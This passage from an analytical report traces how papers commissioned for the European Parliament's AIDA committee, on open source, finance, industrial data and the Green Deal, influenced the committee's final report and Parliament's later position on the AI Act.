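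The researchers' main argument for open source was that shared code lowers the cost of entry. A small company or a town council can build on existing tools and spend its money on the parts specific to its own work. More suppliers can then compete, and customers depend less on any one of them. Outsiders can also inspect the code for bias and security flaws. For these reasons, they thought open source could strengthen Europe's "digital sovereignty", its ability to manage without foreign technology companies.

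The research also covered the limits of open source. Outsiders learn little from published code if the data behind it is secret, and most citizens couldn't read the code anyway. Volunteers can abandon a project, and much open-source software comes without technical support. Attackers exploited a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used open-source tool, to take control of applications that relied on it. Munich's city administration moved its computers to open-source software in 2006, went back to Windows in 2020 and was soon discussing a return to open source.

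The case that open source saves public bodies money is weak. The most relevant figure is a Dutch government estimate that it could save €1.1 billion a year by releasing its own software as open source. Theben and colleagues also cite Finnish savings, including €370 million from reducing local authorities' tasks, but these come from digitalisation in general, so they are not evidence about open source. The researchers found "a clear lack of economic research" on the costs and benefits for public bodies.

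The most useful of the seven recommendations on open-source AI is the first, to develop a method for deciding which public services are suitable for it. The others are to support local technology companies and developers, improve access to data, help public bodies produce open-source AI themselves, favour it in public procurement and encourage people to share tools.

The AI Act, as adopted, gives open source some relief:

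- It exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's bans or have to meet its transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.
- Developers of open general-purpose models do not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that allows people to use, change and redistribute it.
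- They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.
- The relief from documentation ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of computing power used in training.

An open-weight model with a restrictive licence therefore does not qualify, and neither do the most powerful open models.

The hope for sovereignty has only partly come true. European organisations can now run capable models on their own computers without asking permission. But Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model on one independent index in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Europeans who rely on it still depend on a foreign company for the next version.

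### Finance

AIDA also commissioned the finance paper, whose cover names the committee. *Artificial Intelligence market and capital flows* (Calzolari, 2021), by an economist at the European University Institute, explained AI's spread as a cycle. More data and better tools make information cheaper, which makes predictions cheaper. Firms can then decide faster and with fewer errors, or leave some decisions to machines. Successful uses attract investment and produce more data, which improves later predictions.

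Finance suits this cycle because its products are immaterial and depend on information. A lender has to predict whether a borrower will repay, and an insurer whether a customer will claim. In a 2020 survey for the World Economic Forum, 85% of financial firms already used AI in some form, though this figure doesn't show how much they relied on it.

Calzolari expected customers to gain too. Cheaper predictions should make it worthwhile for banks to assess people and small businesses they had found too costly to serve, and he thought AI could make finance more democratic "if properly adopted". The same systems could also discriminate unfairly between borrowers. Trading or pricing programs might learn to coordinate, which would amount to collusion, and AI could become a new source of market instability.

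He also listed market concentration among the dangers. The cycle he described could lead to this, because the firm with the most data makes the best predictions, wins more customers and so collects still more data. Large technology companies start with an advantage. Amazon, which is not a bank, lent more than $3 billion to small businesses between 2011 and 2017. New lenders like this can widen access to credit at first but leave borrowers with fewer choices later.

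Calzolari advised regulators to address each risk of AI in finance specifically and otherwise support the technology, rather than restrict it just because the list of risks is long. This is sensible for banks, which supervisors already watch closely. It is harder to apply to "shadow banking" (lending outside the regulated banking system), where he acknowledged that some services escape regulation.

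Calzolari expected that for decades finance would use only "narrow" AI, built for specific and well-defined settings. That forecast already looks too cautious, because banks now use general-purpose language models for tasks as different as programming and customer service.

### Why firms share so little data

The consultancy Ecorys wrote AIDA's briefing on industrial data, which deals with companies' reluctance to share data from their machines and operations. Another paper, by Codagnone and colleagues, helps to explain that reluctance by pointing out that sharing depends on incentives, business models, company culture and trust, as well as on law. A manufacturer that shares its data bears the cost and risk immediately, while much of the benefit may go to someone else, possibly a competitor.

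EU law added to the uncertainty because it was unclear whether its database rules, which dated from 1996, protected data that machines generate automatically. Companies could not always tell what they owned or what they would give up by sharing data.

Theben and colleagues warned that publishing more public data could favour large companies, because the commercial value comes from combining open data with a firm's own data, and large firms have more of it. They recommended support for voluntary sharing and new structures through which public bodies and companies could exchange data.

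The EU went further with the Data Act. Since September 2025, it has given people and companies that use connected products, from cars to factory machines, a right to the data those products generate and to have it passed to another firm. A farmer, for example, can have a tractor's data sent to an independent repair shop. This gets around manufacturers' reluctance to share data from connected products, but companies still need a reason to share most other industrial data.

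## How much of the research reached AIDA's final report?

Parliament cited all nine commissioned papers in AIDA's final report, but readers can trace only two points in the text to them with much confidence. The count of member states comes from the Green Deal study, and the call for environmental impact assessments probably does too. The papers influenced the report's outline less than the committee's hearings did, and its tone less than bargaining between political groups did.

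### From draft to final vote

Voss's draft, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is dated 2 November 2021, and he presented it to the committee a week later. It has 165 paragraphs, fewer than he wanted, because Parliament limits the length of such reports. He left out many recommendations, promised to bring them back as amendments and put the complete version on his own website. That version is also a European Parliament (2021) document numbered PE 680.928, but it has 55 pages instead of 37.

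Members tabled at least 1,108 amendments. The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), one of five batches, opens with an amendment from five centre-left members on how the EU should supervise its AI laws. Voss had preferred a board of existing authorities to "a costly new EU Agency for AI". In the final report, Parliament mentions neither body and calls for consistent coordination and enforcement.

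The groups settled their differences through compromise amendments. By 10 February 2022 they had finished only the first chapter and parts of the second, such as health, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report debated*. The Green Deal and job security were still in dispute. On 22 March the committee adopted every compromise, and the amendments they replaced lapsed, as the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022) records. This makes influence hard to trace, because the wording of a compromise doesn't show who suggested it.

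The committee then approved the whole report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. All the votes cast by Voss's European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists, Renew and the Greens were in favour. Both votes against came from The Left, and the abstentions came from two right-wing groups. The full European Parliament adopted the text on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

### What the citations show

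The list of research hardly changed between the draft and the final report:

| Research cited | Draft, November 2021 | Final report, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| DG IPOL studies | 9 | 11 |
| EPRS studies | 14 | 15 |
| AIDA working papers | 6 | 6 |

The two new DG IPOL entries were *Europe's Digital Decade and Autonomy* and the survey of digital law by Codagnone and colleagues. The other eight papers commissioned for AIDA were already in the draft. All eight had come out at least three months before it, so Voss had time to use them.

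A citation doesn't prove that Voss used a paper, only that someone listed it. The entry for the finance paper is missing a word in both versions ("the DG IPOL of May 2021"), and nobody corrected it in five months. Voss also cited Franke, who did not want Europe to join an "AI race", but then wrote about a "race for AI leadership". Someone may also have used a paper without citing it. The European Parliament did not cite AIDA's working paper on agriculture and food security, although Voss covered both subjects in his draft.

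Footnotes are better evidence because each is attached to a particular claim. Six footnotes in Voss's draft cite Parliament's own research. Two cite *Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2020 study for the industry committee, two cite an EPRS study and two cite AIDA working papers. None cites a paper commissioned for AIDA. Only two of the six remain in the final report, one citing the 2020 study and the other citing the working paper on the Green Deal.

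### Hearings or commissioned papers?

The report centres on six case studies, on health, the Green Deal, external policy and security, competitiveness, democracy and the labour market. AIDA's six cited working papers cover the same subjects, and in the draft the case studies follow the order of the working papers in the citations. Voss wrote that he had chosen the main topics of the committee's hearings, and the working papers also came from those hearings. Two of the subjects, health and democracy, had no commissioned paper.

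The final report's outline came from the hearings, but the origins of its text are more mixed, as the Green Deal case study shows. That case study is the best one to test because its subject had both a working paper and a full commissioned study.

- **Ten times the savings.** The claim that digital technology could cut ten times the emissions it causes comes from the working paper, which Voss credited in a footnote.
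- **A 4% cut in world emissions.** Voss took this from the 2020 study. It matches the top of the estimate by PwC and Microsoft that the Green Deal study had criticised, but Parliament kept it.
- **Six member states.** Voss was concerned that only six countries had a strong focus on using AI for the Green Deal. Gailhofer and colleagues had reached that number in their comparison of member states' AI strategies, two months after the working paper came out. Any other source would have had to repeat their work or copy it.
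- **Electricity.** The figures of 7% of the world's electricity, rising to 13% by 2030, are in the Green Deal study but not in Voss's draft. Members added them later. They also added a Commission study on energy-efficient cloud computing to the citations, and that could equally be the source.
- **Self-driving cars.** In his draft, Voss expected autonomous vehicles to help reduce transport's environmental footprint. Members removed this. The change fits the study's warning that automated cars might increase emissions, but it could be a coincidence.

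Of these five points, only the count of six countries clearly came from the commissioned study. Parliament did not credit the study for it.

### Testing four recommendations

The same test works for recommendations. A match is strong if a specific figure or proposal recurs in the final report and appears in no other cited source, and weak if only the theme recurs. The table applies the test to one recommendation from each of four papers, with paragraph numbers from the committee's report of 5 April 2022.

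| Paper | Recommendation | Closest text in the final report | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Deal | Develop environmental impact assessments for AI | More assessments, with clear rules and guidelines for them (185) | Probably strong |
| Diplomacy | Create a European Security Commission on AI, with members from government, business and civil society | Analyse AI's effect on European security together with similar groups (285) | Weak |
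| Working conditions | Examine whether the GDPR protects workers well enough against AI monitoring | Protect workers from undue surveillance, and consult them before using AI (203, 228) | Weak |
| Digital law | Clarify how the AI Act fits with laws on privacy, cybersecurity and platforms | Map existing laws before proposing new ones, to prevent overlaps (123) | Weak |

Of the three weak matches, diplomacy is the closest. Parliament wanted much the same work done by much the same people, but did not ask for the new body Franke had proposed. On relations with the US, she advised starting with less contentious work than common standards. Parliament instead proposed a transatlantic working group on those standards (266), while still counting on trustworthiness to give EU companies a competitive advantage (70).

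On working conditions, Parliament went further than Deshpande and colleagues, who wanted the EU to examine the law. Parliament condemned AI surveillance at work, which often happens without workers' knowledge, and said that employers should not be allowed to do it (80). Voss had only been "concerned" about it in his draft. An EPRS study on digital surveillance and the future of work, which Parliament also cited, is an obvious alternative source.

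The survey of digital law had the least chance to influence the text. It came out more than six weeks after the deadline for amendments, so its findings could enter only through compromise amendments. Parliament's request that the Commission map existing laws addresses a fault that Codagnone and colleagues found in the impact assessment for the AI Act. But such mapping is also standard advice under the EU's "better regulation" policy, which Parliament mentions in the report's previous paragraph.

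Another possible match is with the open source paper, in which Theben and colleagues recommended favouring open-source AI in public procurement. Voss's draft doesn't mention this, but in the final report Parliament suggested using procurement to require open-source software "where appropriate" (140). The proposal is specific, though open-source advocates had been making it for years.

### One proposal, from study to law

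Gailhofer and colleagues called for environmental impact assessments in May 2021. Six months later, the longer version of Voss's draft included the idea as a "need for clear rules and guidelines". He cut that paragraph for length, so the official draft has only one paragraph on sustainability and nothing about assessing AI's impact. The idea is in the final report, and comparing that report with only the official draft would wrongly suggest that other members had introduced it.

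The final report has 13 paragraphs on sustainability. In paragraph 185, Parliament kept Voss's phrase almost word for word and added demands for many more assessments, evidence of the environmental footprint of large AI applications, and public access to data centres' environmental figures. It also wanted assessments to cover a system's whole life cycle, from making the hardware to disposing of it. But it did not ask for mandatory assessments before large-scale use, the most demanding part of the study's proposal.

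Another paragraph looks like a muddled version of the study's point that nobody had a good method for assessing AI's indirect effects. Parliament wrote instead that it was not currently possible "to use AI to fully measure environmental impacts" (45).

The Green Deal study is probably the source of the proposal, given the timing and wording, but the AIDA working paper on the Green Deal or an EPRS study on the ethics of AI could also have prompted it.

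Parliament took up the subject again in June 2023, in its negotiating position on the AI Act. It wanted high-risk AI systems to be able to record their energy consumption and to allow measurement of their environmental impact throughout their life cycle. Organisations using such systems would have had to assess foreseeable harm to the environment. Researchers at the Öko-Institut, which produced the Green Deal study, called the environmental requirements "reasonable and feasible" in *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act*, but thought the Act's selection of high-risk systems did not suit environmental problems well. Gailhofer wanted more ways for environmental scientists and civil society to be heard as the law developed, according to an Öko-Institut press release.

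Most of these duties disappeared in negotiations with the Council. The AI Act adopted in 2024 has weaker provisions:

- Developers of general-purpose models must document the known or estimated energy consumption of each model. The information is for regulators, not the public, and the Act's relief for open-source models applies here too.
- The Commission must ask Europe's standards bodies for ways to document and reduce the energy and other resources that high-risk systems use. It must also ask for standards on developing general-purpose models efficiently.
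- Companies can sign voluntary codes of conduct that cover environmental sustainability.
- Providers of high-risk systems must report serious harm to the environment, as they must report serious harm to people's health.
- By August 2028 the Commission must review progress on the standards for general-purpose models and consider whether binding measures are necessary.

None of this requires anyone to assess a system's environmental impact before using it widely. The energy provisions also don't cover indirect harm, such as the harm from AI that helps oil companies decide where to drill.

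*Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, a European technical report from 2025, covers how to quantify AI's environmental impact and assess it over the life cycle. This is close to what Parliament requested in 2022, but the report is not binding.

### Too much talk of a race?

The draft's tone drew more criticism than its sources. Bertuzzi (2022) reported that progressive groups criticised Voss for concentrating on international competition and portraying the EU as inevitably falling behind. In the draft, Voss called the "global tech race" a "fight for survival" and repeatedly described existential threats to European democracy and prosperity.

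Members toned down this language and changed some of the policy too:

| Subject | Voss's version | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| If the EU doesn't act | It becomes a "digital colony" of China, the US and others | It has to follow rules and standards set by others |
| Risk | The vast majority of AI systems are almost or completely risk-free | The majority are low-risk, but some already discriminate by race and sex |
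| Police use of AI | Real-time facial recognition in selected places | No support for real-time facial recognition; human oversight and a means of redress |
| Autonomous weapons | Concern about Russian and Chinese research | An international ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| Privacy law | A limited revision of the GDPR (longer version only) | More uniform application of the GDPR |

They also corrected an error by Voss, who had written that AI would add €11 billion to the world economy by 2030 and that this almost matched China's GDP. The final figure is €11 trillion.

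Critics from the University of Amsterdam, writing in Euractiv in 2022, also found the draft too permissive on health. Voss had said that AI could save millions of lives, complained that consent rules delayed medical research, and welcomed health apps that reduced the need to see a professional. He mainly proposed to address public mistrust by teaching people about AI's benefits.

The final report dropped or changed all four points. Parliament wrote that AI should only support medical staff, under constant human oversight, and that people should learn about its risks as well as its benefits. It warned about data breaches from health apps and noted the limitations of AI diagnosis during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also asked for tests similar to clinical trials and opposed letting insurers use health-app data to discriminate on price. The recommendations on health grew from one paragraph to fifteen,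 though some of these may have been in Voss's longer version. It is unclear whether the Amsterdam critics had any effect, since the groups had already settled at least part of the text on health by 10 February.

Voss argued that Europe had to be competitive to protect its values. "We run the risk that EU values will be marginalised", he told the committee, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft 'Voss' report presented to European Parliament*, and he warned that European companies would be sidelined. In his explanatory statement he wrote that if the EU did not set standards for AI, others would, which could bring more surveillance, disinformation and social scoring. He wanted strict rules only for high-risk uses, so that companies had room to innovate. All nine EPP members who took part in the committee's final vote supported the report.

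His argument has some force. A regulator has less say over a technology that other countries develop, and the investment figures in both versions show how far behind the EU was. But he could have made this argument without calling most AI almost risk-free. The compromise kept the aim of catching up and put more weight on people's rights. Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss' report adopted in European Parliament committee* described the result as a plan to close the EU's gap by 2030 while protecting fundamental rights and democracies.

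Members removed from the text they voted on Voss's claim that the EU meets none of the preconditions for making full use of AI. The claim remains in his explanatory statement, which is attached to the final report almost unchanged because members do not vote on such statements.

### The link to Parliament's position on the AI Act

Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The position's clearest link to AIDA is the people who worked on it. Dragoş Tudorache, AIDA's chair, led Parliament's work on the Act with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist. Voss wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion on the Act, and Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the EPP, wrote the industry committee's. All four had sat on AIDA and voted for its report.

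Parliament's standing committees did not have to follow AIDA's report. In his draft, Voss had asked for a digital committee with legislative powers and had given each of several standing committees a list of subjects to pursue until it existed. Parliament kept only a general request that its "relevant committees" follow up. Tudorache and Benifei published their first draft on the AI Act in April 2022, before the full Parliament had voted on AIDA's report.

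The two texts do overlap on some points. In AIDA's report, Parliament recommended drawing on the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, when defining AI. A year later it proposed a definition very close to the OECD's, along with the environmental duties described above. Neither proposal proves that members were working from AIDA's report, since the OECD's definition was well known and environmental groups were lobbying for such duties.

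Parliament's position in 2023 also differed greatly from AIDA's report. Parliament now wanted to ban real-time facial recognition in public places, which it had not requested in the report. It also wanted special duties for developers of "foundation models", the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. AIDA's report could hardly have inspired those duties, because in it Parliament still described AI as able to solve only "clearly defined tasks in domain-specific niches".
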